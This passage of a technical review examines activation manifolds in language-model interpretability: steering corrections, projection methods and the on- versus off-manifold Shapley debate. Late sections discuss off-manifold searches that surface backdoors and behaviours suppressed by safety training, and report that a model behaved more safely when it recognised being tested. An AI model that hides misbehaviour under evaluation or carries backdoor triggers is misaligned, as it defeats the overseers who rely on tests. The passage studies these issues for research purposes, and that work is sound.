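The energy measure also treats every point on the behaviour manifold as natural, although the spline fills the gaps between only seven average outputs. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, sentences that left the day uncertain moved activations towards the centre of the circle, not along the arcs. If a text leaves open whether a flight is on Monday or Thursday, the natural output may be an even split between those two days. The energy measure would rate that output as unnatural and give a better score to one centred on Tuesday and Wednesday.

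Deep Manifold's *Single Token Geometry 04*, a critique by a proponent of a rival theory, objects that the fitted curves are only traces of the network's computation and that Wurgaft and colleagues do not explain why activations and outputs should have matching shapes. The choice of layer may partly explain the match. Only a few layers separate layer 28 from the output, so activations that are close together there are likely to produce similar outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer. The match may be weaker in earlier layers, where the model is still computing it.

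All these concepts are also unusually easy to put in order, and in the language tasks the answer shows the concept's value. Wurgaft and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether concepts such as refusal, sycophancy and persuasion have a geometry that can be found in the same way. There is no obvious list of values between refusing a request and accepting it, and a single next token may indicate little about how sycophantic an answer will be.

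### Can fitted manifolds rule out false explanations?

Curved manifolds may also help researchers explain how networks work. Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm by swapping variables, which it isolates with a linear transformation. If networks store information along curves, a curved transformation might isolate those variables better.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this freedom can make the test meaningless. It proves that if the transformation can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activation therefore identifies the input, and a sufficiently complex transformation can compute the algorithm's variables from it, even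 if the network doesn't. When the researcher swaps a variable, the inverse transformation can produce whatever activation gives the required output. A perfect match can therefore come from the transformation rather than from the network's own computation.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The researchers' transformations still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the task of completing sentences about people such as Mary and John.

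Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that manifolds could help exclude such explanations. A researcher would first fit a manifold to natural activations, then use positions along it, such as the angle around the weekday circle, as the variables to swap. The transformation could then no longer produce an unnatural activation just because it gives the right output.

Requiring edits to stay on the manifold would rule out some false explanations, but not all. A complicated transformation could still pair each swap with an unrelated natural activation that happens to give the required answer. The simplicity of the curve probably matters more. A smooth curve through seven averages in a sensible order leaves little room to encode a whole algorithm, but a very flexible manifold could allow false explanations again.

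Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested the suggestion. Their experiments change a model's final answers, but the problem concerns intermediate steps, such as the sum of two numbers before the model adds a third. One test would fit manifolds in the same way to a trained network and to one with random weights, then swap an intermediate variable in both. If the swaps also worked in the random network, the manifold would not have solved the problem.

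## Does projecting steered activations back keep generated text fluent?

Correcting steered activations with a learned model of natural ones usually makes the text more fluent when the target concept is expressed equally strongly, but strongly steered text often remains incoherent. The correction seems to do more than scale down the whole edit. It is less clear that returning to the manifold causes the improvement, because simpler corrections might work just as well. Methods that project activations towards those of correct or concise reasoning don't test this, since incorrect and long-winded reasoning also produces natural activations.

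### Stronger steering, worse text

Most steering vectors have a range of strengths in which the target concept gets stronger and the text stays fluent. Beyond that range, the text gets worse. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes both stages in an experiment that steered a model towards seven types of question. For five of the types, increasing the strength at first made the questions match the target better while their fluency and format stayed good. Large strengths then damaged both.

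*Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that coherence collapsed at lower steering strengths, and more steeply, when the vector amplified a personality trait than when it suppressed one. Declines in knowledge or fluency did not predict this collapse, so a text with a good fluency score may still not make sense.

### An explanation based on distance

Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to growing distance from the manifold. For each prompt they took two fixed answers, such as a positive and a negative review of the same restaurant. If the model gives these answers the probabilities p and n, they define

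preference = ln(p/n)

utility = ln((p + n)/(1 − p − n))

Preference measures how strongly the model favours the target concept. Utility is meant to measure whether the model can still do the task, whether the review is positive or negative. For example, if p = 0.06 and n = 0.02, the preference is 1.10 and the utility is −2.44. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.001, the preference rises to 3.40 and the utility falls to −3.44.

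To explain the curves, they introduce a validity D(m), which is meant to show how well the later layers can decode an activation steered with strength m. For positive strengths it has the form

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)^(−k)

where m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation is supposed to meet the manifold, and L and k control how fast validity falls on either side. Negative strengths have their own three constants. Utility is then βD(m) + b, and preference is (αm + β)D(m) + b, with separate values of β and b for each. Preference therefore grows in a straight line while validity is close to 1, and levels off or collapses as validity falls.

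Xu and colleagues measured only preference and utility at each steering strength, not how far the steered activations were from natural ones. They assumed that the manifold exists, that leaving it is harmful, and that this harm accounts for most of the lost utility.

The formulas fit the measurements closely, with an R² above 0.95 in most cases. But utility typically peaks near zero strength and falls smoothly on both sides, and a formula with this many adjustable constants should fit almost any curve of that shape. The curve would also have this shape if large edits did harm for some reason other than leaving the manifold.

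As a harder test, Xu and colleagues fitted the curves to training prompts and applied them unchanged to test prompts. For steering vectors, 17 of the 18 utility curves still had an R² of at least 0.96. The preference curves did worse, and one had an R² of −0.14, meaning it predicted less accurately than a constant would have. The method also covers edits to a model's weights, but some of those predictions failed badly, with an R² as low as −12.03.

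The account is also hard to refute. Utility sometimes rose slightly at small steering strengths, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the original activation may not lie exactly on the "utility manifold". But if the manifold is defined as wherever utility is highest, utility must fall as an activation leaves it. Estimating the manifold without using utility would avoid this circularity.

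The utility measure also has a weakness, because it counts only two answers. Utility falls if steering makes the model prefer an equally good review that is worded differently.

### Adding noise and removing it

Luo and colleagues tried to repair steered activations directly with their diffusion model of natural activations, which they call a generative latent prior. To train it, they mixed each natural activation z with random noise ε, in the proportions

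(1 − t)z + tε

for a random t between 0 and 1. The prior learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the activation to the noise, and a step in the opposite direction removes some of the noise. It needs no labels, unlike the curves that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to single concepts.

The correction works as follows:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Rescale each coordinate so that natural activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
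3. Mix the result with an equal amount of random noise (t = 0.5).
4. Use the prior to remove the noise in 20 steps.
5. Undo the rescaling and let the language model continue.

Adding more noise lets the prior repair larger faults in the activation, but it also removes more of the original activation and of the intended edit.

The correction can only be as good as the prior's model of natural activations. Luo and colleagues tested the prior by measuring the Fréchet distance between natural activations and activations it generated from pure noise.

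| Compared with natural activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other natural activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Activations generated by the prior | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The prior achieved a smaller distance than the sparse autoencoder, even though the autoencoder had the easier task because it started from real activations. In both models, the prior's distance was still more than twice the minimum set by sampling error. On the smaller model, the distance fell as the prior grew, from 0.68 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.53 with 3.3 billion, which is more parameters than the language model itself has.

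### Sentiment, features and personas

Luo and colleagues tested the correction on three kinds of steering vector. In each test, they varied the steering strength with and without the correction, and scored the text for the target concept and for fluency.

In the sentiment experiment, Llama 1B continued 100 neutral openings while being steered toward a positive tone. The steering vector was the difference between two average activations. A language model scored the continuations for positive tone and fluency, and both scores were better with priors trained using more computing power. The correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation.

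A repeat of the test on Llama 8B used 1,000 openings, a separate sentiment classifier, and a fluency score based on how well the language model could predict the text. The correction improved the trade-off for both positive and negative sentiment. In one example, the uncorrected model's continuation of "as a young child," kept repeating a claim about having been a very good student, while the corrected model's continuation began a story about a little girl. The two settings had the same average fluency score. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so this score probably understates the improvement.

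**Sparse autoencoder directions.** Luo and colleagues chose 500 directions at random from a sparse autoencoder for Llama 8B, steered the model along each one, and compared the generated text with a published description of the feature. Steering can fail because the description does not match the direction, or because the direction leads off the manifold. Correcting the steered activations improved the trade-off between concept and fluency, which they take as evidence that leaving the manifold causes at least some of the failures.

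The persona experiments steered instruction-tuned Llama 8B towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, with 200 answers for each persona. The correction gave higher concept scores at the same fluency for all three.

The corrected text was still often poor. The corrected "evil" answers that Luo and colleagues print come from a setting with an average fluency of 34 out of 100. Their printed examples for the sparse autoencoder directions come from settings that scored 0.56 out of 2 without correction and 0.65 with it. In one example, the direction represented proper names and dates, and the prompt asked the model to solve a cubic equation. Correction made the target concept much clearer, but the model wrote about the history of the equation, full of dates, and never solved it. The answer was no more useful than the uncorrected one.

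### A weaker edit or a more natural one?

The correction does weaken the edit. Suppose that after rescaling, natural activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s along some direction, and that the prior has learned this perfectly. An activation at position a along that direction will on average end up at

a × s/√(s² + 1)

when the noise level is 0.5. If s = 3, the activation keeps 95 per cent of its distance from the mean. If s = 1 it keeps 71 per cent, and if s = 0.1 only 10 per cent. The noise hides small natural variation, so the prior treats a large value in such a direction mostly as noise and removes it.

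Even if the correction only weakened the steering, it would allow larger steering vectors before the text became incoherent, and the printed examples are consistent with this. With correction, a sentiment vector 1.6 times the length of the average activation produced text as fluent as a vector 1.2 times that length did without correction. For the evil persona, the matching strengths were 3.0 with correction and 2.0 without.

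The correction must do more than shorten the steering vector, because Luo and colleagues found that it improved fluency at the same concept score over a wide range of strengths. Suppose uncorrected steering gives a concept score of 1.2 and a fluency of 0.8, while a weaker vector gives 0.9 and 1.1. If the correction only shortened the vector, its results would fall on the same curve as these, with more fluency but less of the concept. A corrected result with a concept score of 1.2 and a fluency of 1.1 would lie above that curve.

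This does not show that the activations returned to a manifold. In the calculation above, natural activations have a bell-shaped distribution with no curved surface, and the correction still removes the parts of an edit that are least like natural variation. A linear filter could do the same using only the covariance of natural activations. If such a filter improved the text as much as the prior does, learning the shape of a manifold would be unnecessary. But Luo and colleagues compared the prior only with the original steering vectors, at various strengths.

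The random noise might also help by itself. In many steering failures, the model gets stuck repeating a phrase, and a different random change at each token could break the loop. A control that added noise of a similar size without the denoising would test this.

Some of the benefit of projection may come from repairing a crude steering vector. Xu and colleagues used no projection, but trained their vectors to favour the target answer while keeping both answers likely. They rated the text for the concept, instruction-following and fluency, and combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 2. Across ten concepts, their vectors scored 1.65 in Gemma-2-9B-IT, compared with 1.06 for vectors computed as the difference between two averages. The scores in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct were 1.65 and 1.00. The gap is large, though each concept had only eight test prompts. Luo and colleagues used the weaker kind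 of vector in their sentiment tests, so their correction might add less to a better one.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) makes a stronger claim about a different steering method, which includes safeguards for fluency. Switching the safeguards on made the text more fluent while the steering stayed the same, and the paper concludes that they work by keeping the text on the natural manifold, not by weakening the steering. But the safeguards might cancel part of the steering vector's effect even when the vector itself is unchanged. Supporting the conclusion would require comparing fluency at equal concept strength and measuring distance from natural activations.

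### A test on protein models

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, tested the method independently on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. They trained a prior on 500 million activations from ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model, and steered the hydrophobicity, electric charge and instability of its proteins.

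They started with 40 proteins for each direction of each property and edited them over 30 rounds. In each round they steered 10 per cent of the positions and had the model choose new amino acids there. Without correction, steering up and steering down gave nearly the same results except at the highest strength. With correction, the results differed clearly for all three properties at most strengths.

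The correction therefore made steering more effective, which is hard to explain if the correction only weakens the edit. Hinjos and Urcelay rescaled each steered activation to its original length before correcting it, so the benefit did not come from undoing a change in length. The correction shifted the properties even when the steering strength was zero, but this shift cancels out when steering up is compared with steering down.

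Immediately after a correction, the steered activation was typical of natural ones, measured by the prior's own error. But when Hinjos and Urcelay ran the finished sequences through the model again without steering, the activations were no more typical for corrected proteins than for uncorrected ones. The correction also made no difference to how confidently another model could predict a folded structure. They attribute the loss of structure to the repeated rewriting, because it depended on how much of the protein had changed.

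They also tried to produce four structural features by raising the matching direction in a sparse autoencoder. The correction helped consistently only for helices, which depend on short stretches of the sequence. It made beta strands less common, and no zinc fingers appeared with or without it.

These results may not carry over to text, since ESM-2 fills in positions throughout a sequence instead of generating from left to right. But they show that correcting each activation does not guarantee a natural output. This prior, like Luo and colleagues', treats every position separately, and choices that look typical individually can still form an unusual sequence.

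### Projecting towards correct reasoning

Some methods try to keep activations close to only a subset of natural activations. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) try to keep a model's activations close to those from correct reasoning. They sampled several solutions to each training problem and kept the problems for which the model produced both right and wrong answers.

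For each attention head, they averaged the outputs over the wrong solutions to a problem and subtracted the average over the right ones. The main directions among these differences form the rows of a matrix B. If μ is the average output over all correct solutions, the method checks at each token whether

‖B(a − μ)‖²

exceeds a threshold based on correct solutions. If it does, the method replaces the head's output a with

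a − αBᵀB(a − μ)

With α = 1, this sets the output's components along the error directions to their average over correct solutions and leaves the other components unchanged. Suppose the only error direction is the first coordinate, μ is (2, 5) and a is (6, 1). The new output is (2, 1). The second coordinate stays at 1, even if no correct solution produces that value.

If a head's output has 128 numbers and there are four error directions, the corrected outputs can lie anywhere in a flat 124-dimensional space. The method therefore does not project activations onto a low-dimensional manifold of correct activations.

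The model wrote the wrong solutions without any edit, so their activations are natural too, and a prior trained on all natural activations would give no reason to change them. Activations from correct solutions are a subset of natural activations that the researchers chose for its results, and moving towards that subset is a form of steering. Success shows that the choice was useful, but it is little evidence about whether leaving the activation manifold does harm.

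The table compares this method with inference-time intervention (ITI), an older method that adds a fixed vector to the outputs of attention heads. Accuracy is in per cent, and lower perplexity is better.

| Model and test | Accuracy, no steering | Accuracy, ITI | Accuracy, Li | Perplexity, no steering | Perplexity, ITI | Perplexity, Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH-500 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 53.0 | 1.229 | 1.227 | 1.227 |
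| Llama, GSM8K | 86.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 1.196 | 1.335 | 1.194 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 56.1 | 57.3 | 60.4 | 1.121 | 1.136 | 1.130 |
| Llama, MBPP | 56.2 | 54.8 | 57.4 | 2.978 | 2.250 | 2.970 |
| Gemma, MATH-500 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 1.107 | 1.121 | 1.108 |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 89.9 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 1.710 | 1.293 | 1.210 |
| Gemma, HumanEval | 56.0 | 46.3 | 60.4 | 1.231 | 1.267 | 1.281 |
| Gemma, MBPP | 58.7 | 55.7 | 60.4 | 5.169 | 5.053 | 5.059 |

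Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons with the unsteered model, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in every one. A test that compared the methods problem by problem might be more sensitive. Llama's largest gain, on MATH-500, came from the best of six settings tried on that same benchmark. Four of the six scored between 49.2 and 50.2 per cent, about the same as the best settings of ITI.

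The results show little sign that projection improves fluency. Perplexity was lower than with ITI in four cases, higher in three and equal in one. Li and colleagues also steered a model that writes chemical formulas, where a single wrong symbol can invalidate the whole formula. ITI raised the share of valid formulas from 50.4 to 57.8 per cent. Their method raised it to 54.8 per cent but produced molecules with better binding scores.

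### Shortening the reasoning

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer long after they have found it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, looked for a direction r that separates this behaviour from concise reasoning, and subtracted it from the activations:

h − α(r·h)r

Raising α at first shortened the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model. When α rose above 1.5, the answers grew almost back to their original length, and in one example the model wrote an endless row of zeros.

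Huang and colleagues blamed the parts of r that lie outside the main directions of variation. They pooled activations from overlong and concise reasoning, found that ten directions captured over 70 per cent of the variation, and projected r onto the main directions. This constrains only the edit, so the activation keeps whatever it already had outside the flat subspace those directions span.

With the projected direction, the same model used 440 tokens per problem instead of 1,143 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and its accuracy stayed at about 87.5 per cent. On the harder MATH-500, its average token use fell from 3,824 to 2,239, again with no loss of accuracy. SEAL, a method that adds a fixed vector at paragraph breaks, used 829 tokens on GSM8K and 2,651 on MATH-500.

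The manifold may explain little of this success in shortening answers. In Huang and colleagues' theorem, the unwanted part of r comes from sampling error. Its expected squared length equals the variance outside the subspace times 1/N₁ + 1/N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of overlong and concise examples. They computed r from about 100 examples of each kind, although they had 500. By this formula, using all of them would have cut the squared error to a fifth without any projection.

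The constraint also holds only at one layer, because Huang and colleagues estimated the subspace at a single late layer but applied the direction at every layer. Natural activations at the other layers may vary along quite different directions.

The two groups of activations differ in where their examples end, as well as in the length of the reasoning. The overlong examples end at the word "wait" in the middle of an answer, while the concise ones end with the prompt, before any reasoning has begun. Part of r may therefore encode how far the model has got in its response.

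Projection did not stop the steering from going too far. At α = 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter model used 77 per cent fewer tokens on MATH-500, but its accuracy fell, so Huang and colleagues settled on 0.3. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns that any method that only pushes activations away from overthinking can make the model think too little, because it has no target to stop at. The paper reports that efficient reasoning steps occupy a concentrated region, which could serve as that target.

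## When is an edit off the manifold the better choice?

Leaving the manifold is the better choice when two concepts always occur together in natural activations and a researcher wants to know which of them the network uses. It can also uncover behaviour that a sample of ordinary text would miss. Simple linear edits with no manifold constraint often work well enough, though their side effects are hard to predict. All of these edits show what a network can do, but researchers need further tests to find out whether it does the same on ordinary inputs.

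### Two features that always agree

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, which are either both 0 or both 1 on every natural input. For example, h₁ might be 1 for women and h₂ might be 1 for nurses, in a set of biographies where every woman is a nurse and no man is. The network outputs h₁, so it uses gender and ignores profession.

The only natural activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A constrained edit can move from the first to the second, which changes the output from 0 to 1. But the same would happen in many other networks, as the table shows.

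| Output of the network | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (h₁ + h₂)/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h₁ + max(0, h₂ − h₁) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No constrained edit can tell these four networks apart. The two unnatural activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), separate them immediately.

The last row shows the risk of doing so. Its second term is a hidden pathway that an edit from (0, 0) to (0, 1) switches on, which makes profession look important.

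A supporter of constrained edits could also reply that the correlation comes from the data and that better data would remove it. Male nurses exist, and their biographies would produce natural activations near (0, 1). In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several image models on the same data while forcing each to use different features. In one case, three models gave the same answers to most questions about images but relied on different parts of the picture. Distinguishing such models requires images that break the usual correlations, such as a bird in a street.

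Teney and colleagues nevertheless kept a manifold constraint, because without it their models might have differed only in directions that never matter for real images. They recommend estimating the manifold from a broad collection of images, ideally including the unusual kinds that the model will meet later. An image of a bird in a street can then lie on the manifold even if no training image shows one. They found that strict projection made training too difficult, so they used a penalty for leaving the manifold instead.

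Collecting more varied data is the best answer when the missing combination could occur, but some combinations can't. The word "nurse" always has five letters, so no text can show how a model would treat the same word if it had six. To test whether the model uses its encoding of word length, a researcher may have to change only that encoding, which would likely move the activation off the manifold.

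### When the correlation is strong but imperfect

A constraint can hinder an edit even when every combination of two concepts occurs naturally. If the concepts each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, activations have a standard deviation of 1.38 in the direction where both concepts increase together, but only 0.32 in the direction where one increases and the other decreases.

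To change the first concept alone, an edit needs equal parts of both directions, but MANCE weights each direction by how far the neighbouring activations spread along it. If the neighbours varied in this way, MANCE would turn a gradient pointing only at the first concept into an edit that changes the second by 0.63 for every 1 it changes the first. A method that kept only the direction with the larger spread would change both concepts equally.

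This may partly explain why, at the strictest damage limit Avitan and colleagues set, MANCE++ covered 39 of 40 image attributes when the controls were weakly correlated but only 19 when they were strongly correlated.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Researchers who explain machine learning models' predictions have argued about the same problem for years. They often use the Shapley value, a tool from game theory that divides the credit for a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the model's input features, and the result is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

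To calculate Shapley values, one adds the features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the expected prediction, and averages over every possible order. The difficulty is what to do about features that have not been added yet, since the model needs a value for each of them. There are two main options:

- **Off-manifold:** fill in values from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are. This can create impossible inputs.
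- **On-manifold:** fill in values only from cases that match the known features.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the off-manifold option with an example much like the one above. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs x₁. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the difference to divide between the two features is 0.5.

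| Known features | Expected output, off-manifold | Expected output, on-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The model does not use x₂, so adding x₂ off the manifold never changes the expected output, and x₂ gets no credit. On the manifold, adding x₂ first raises the expected output by 0.5, and adding it second changes nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25, which gives it half of the credit.

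Janzing and colleagues explain the error as confusing observing a feature's value with setting it. If we observe that x₂ is 1, we can infer that x₁ is also 1, but setting x₂ to 1 doesn't change x₁. Finding out what an input does to the output means setting that input, so they conclude that the other features should keep their usual distribution.

### The case for staying on the manifold

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that the off-manifold option runs the model on inputs it wasn't trained to handle. Its outputs on those inputs may be meaningless, and so may their average.

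They demonstrate the problem on synthetic data, where the right answer is known. The data has 20 features, all normally noisy copies of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1 per cent of cases, the first five features copy the opposite value instead. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation should give those five features the most credit. Off-manifold Shapley values failed to do this in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds with the most noise. On-manifold values failed much less often.

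The off-manifold values failed because mixing features from different cases creates new outliers. If some features come from a case where the hidden value is 0 and others from a case where it is 1, the mixture looks abnormal even when both original cases were normal. This problem is real, but the example suits on-manifold methods particularly well because it defines outliers by a broken correlation.

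Frye and colleagues' other main example is harder to interpret. They trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further to stop depending on the input for sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of people. Its off-manifold Shapley value for sex was zero, but its on-manifold value was similar to the original's. They conclude that the off-manifold value hid the network's dependence on sex.

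Both values are defensible. Changing the input for sex has almost no effect on the new network, presumably because the network gets the same information from other inputs. An engineer who wants to know whether deleting that input would matter needs the off-manifold value. Someone looking for discrimination needs the on-manifold value, which shows that the predictions still vary with sex. But the on-manifold value doesn't show whether the network infers a person's sex or relies on something correlated with it, such as working hours.

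### Does the right choice depend on the purpose?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither option is right in general, because off-manifold values describe the model while on-manifold values describe the data.

They illustrate the first with loan applicants who want to reduce their predicted risk of default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the off-manifold ranking.

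The off-manifold ranking was almost certain to do best in this test. In a linear model, the off-manifold Shapley value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ is its average. This is exactly how much the score changes when that feature is set to its average and the others stay the same. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature at a time, which may not be realistic.

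For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the rest. The on-manifold ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out. This suits a biologist, who wants to find the genes that affect the response and doesn't care which of them the model used.

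Most researchers who edit activations want to learn about the network itself, so by this argument an off-manifold edit suits them better. But such an edit can change the output through a direction that the network may not use on ordinary inputs, as the MLP patch in GPT-2 showed.

The matter remains unsettled. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy".

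### Attempts at a compromise

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, show that someone can manipulate both on-manifold and off-manifold Shapley values by changing the model only where data are scarce. They address this by multiplying the model's output by the data density, so that unlikely inputs have little influence.

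*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an example in which multiplying the model's output by the data density makes the attributions badly wrong. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, and the model computes exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so the product is proportional to exp(−x₂²/2). All the credit therefore goes to x₂, which the model ignores, and none to x₁, the only feature it uses.

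Taufiq and colleagues propose a different compromise. They set the chosen features by hand, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but average only over the resulting inputs that lie on the manifold. They tested this on a model that uses only the first of two features, which have a correlation of 0.85, and altered the model outside a region estimated to contain 99.9 per cent of the data. The table shows how often, out of 500 inputs, each method gave more credit to the second feature.

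| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | 0% | more than 50% |
| Compromise | 4% | about 10% |

On-manifold values had this error for more than 30 per cent of inputs in the original model. The compromise is therefore much better than staying strictly on the manifold, and it is much harder to manipulate than values that ignore the manifold. A larger region brings the results closer to the off-manifold values but makes them easier to manipulate.

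It doesn't help when two features are perfectly correlated, however, because no method that stays on the manifold can separate their effects. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, setting x₂ to 1 gives either (0, 1) or (1, 1), and only (1, 1) is on the manifold. The expected output is then 1, as in the on-manifold column of the table, so x₂ again gets half of the credit.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes into account why the features are correlated. Its values match the off-manifold ones when the features share a common cause, and the on-manifold ones when each influences the other. The coordinates of an activation at one layer are closer to the common-cause case, because they all come from earlier layers and do not directly affect one another. This supports changing one coordinate alone to find out what it does. A researcher who wants the correlated coordinates to change as well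 can edit an earlier layer, or the input text, and let the network compute the rest.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

The second reason to leave the manifold is that the estimated manifold may be too small. For example, someone may have trained a backdoor into the model, which is a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. Text containing the trigger produces natural activations, but a sample of ordinary text is unlikely to include the trigger, so edits constrained to a manifold estimated from that sample would probably never reveal the backdoor.

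An edit off the manifold may be the better choice when searching for behaviours that aren't known in advance. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 forum post, describes a search that is not constrained to the manifold. It adds a vector to an early layer and adjusts it to change the later activations as much as possible. Starting from a single prompt, the search found vectors that produced a variety of coherent behaviours, including ones that safety training had suppressed and ones that depended on a backdoor.

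A neural network can be compared to a computer program in which some code runs in normal use and some would run only if a person altered the program's memory. The code that ran is enough to explain a particular output, but finding out whether the program contains something dangerous requires looking at the rest as well.

But the results of such a search may reveal little about how the model produces the behaviour naturally. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, another forum post, started with one vector from this kind of search and looked for others at right angles to it with a similar effect. If the manifold has 40 dimensions near a given activation, 800 vectors at right angles to one another can have, on average, at most 40/800, or 5 per cent, of their squared length inside its tangent space. Unless the manifold's dimension is far higher than most estimates suggest,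 most of these vectors must point almost entirely off it. They cannot all correspond to how the model normally decides to write code.

Steering a model into harmful behaviour does not show that a prompt could do the same, so *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* recommends that safety evaluations treat the risks from steering and prompting separately. A prompt might still produce the same behaviour through different activations, but the general warning is right, because a search that can move activations anywhere has far more freedom than a person typing text.

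Whether a behaviour found by steering is a risk depends on who has access to the model. If anyone can download the weights, anyone can steer the model, so the behaviour is a risk even if no prompt can produce it. If users can only send text, the researcher should look for a prompt that triggers the behaviour. That prompt should be fairly normal text, because an optimiser that may use any string of tokens can also find very strange inputs.

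Steering can also create conditions that are hard to create with text. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* cites an Anthropic report that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. When researchers steered the model to suppress its awareness of being tested, unsafe behaviour increased, and in one trial the rate of misaligned behaviour reached 8 per cent. This result is a good reason not to rely on the standard tests alone, but the 8 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the steering may have changed more than the model's awareness of being tested.

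### Simple linear edits often work

The third reason is that adding a fixed vector or removing a single direction is quick, needs no estimate of the manifold, and often has the intended effect.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five linear methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to change refusal, bias or hallucination, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. The most reliable methods used the difference between two average activations, the simplest kind of direction. These worked best for refusal and bias, although the gains for bias were less than 20 per cent of the possible improvement. Results for hallucination varied widely between models.

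Reasoning changed by less than 2 per cent on average, but social behaviours, such as flattering the user or claiming human traits, got worse by up to 76 per cent. Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political leaning by up to 25 per cent to the right or 28 per cent to the left, depending on the model.

The manifold constraint hypothesis predicts these side effects, but they are not evidence for it, because Siu and colleagues did not measure how far the edited activations were from natural ones or test a constrained edit for comparison. They suggest that models may encode several behaviours in overlapping directions. If so, an edit could change the wrong behaviour without leaving the manifold.

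They also reduced the side effects without estimating a manifold. Their standard procedure rejected any steering setting that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this check, the side effects often more than doubled. Applying the edit only to prompts that resembled the target cases also helped, except for bias, where the method could not distinguish the relevant prompts from ordinary ones.

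Average results can hide many failures. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering vectors are effective on average, but their effects vary between inputs and are unreliable for many behaviours. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which many behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength, and some changed in the opposite direction from that intended.

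Curvature might explain some of these failures. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested this on artificial manifolds with curvature adjustable from 0.1 to 20. Linear steering broke down above a curvature of about 8, while a method that followed the curve stayed stable. Above 10, the curved method deviated from the local tangent space a third as much as linear steering did. If real activation manifolds are only slightly curved over the length of an edit, linear steering should do little harm, but experiments on artificial manifolds cannot establish how curved the real ones are.

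A better linear edit may also be enough. Putting an instruction in the prompt changes behaviour without editing any activations, so the activations stay natural. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared steering with prompting and found that popular steering methods poorly imitate the effects of prompts on activations. A prompt affects some tokens more than others, whereas most steering adds the same vector to every token. The paper's method keeps a single direction but varies the strength between tokens, depending on the activation. It worked better than existing steering methods, especially when the text had to stay coherent, and compared well with prompting in two sets of tests.

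Prompting still did better on complex instructions, which a single direction could not represent. Prompting is the obvious choice when an instruction is enough, since it cannot leave the manifold. Steering is more useful when the model does not follow the instruction, or when the researcher wants to test one direction on its own.

### The same question in neuroscience

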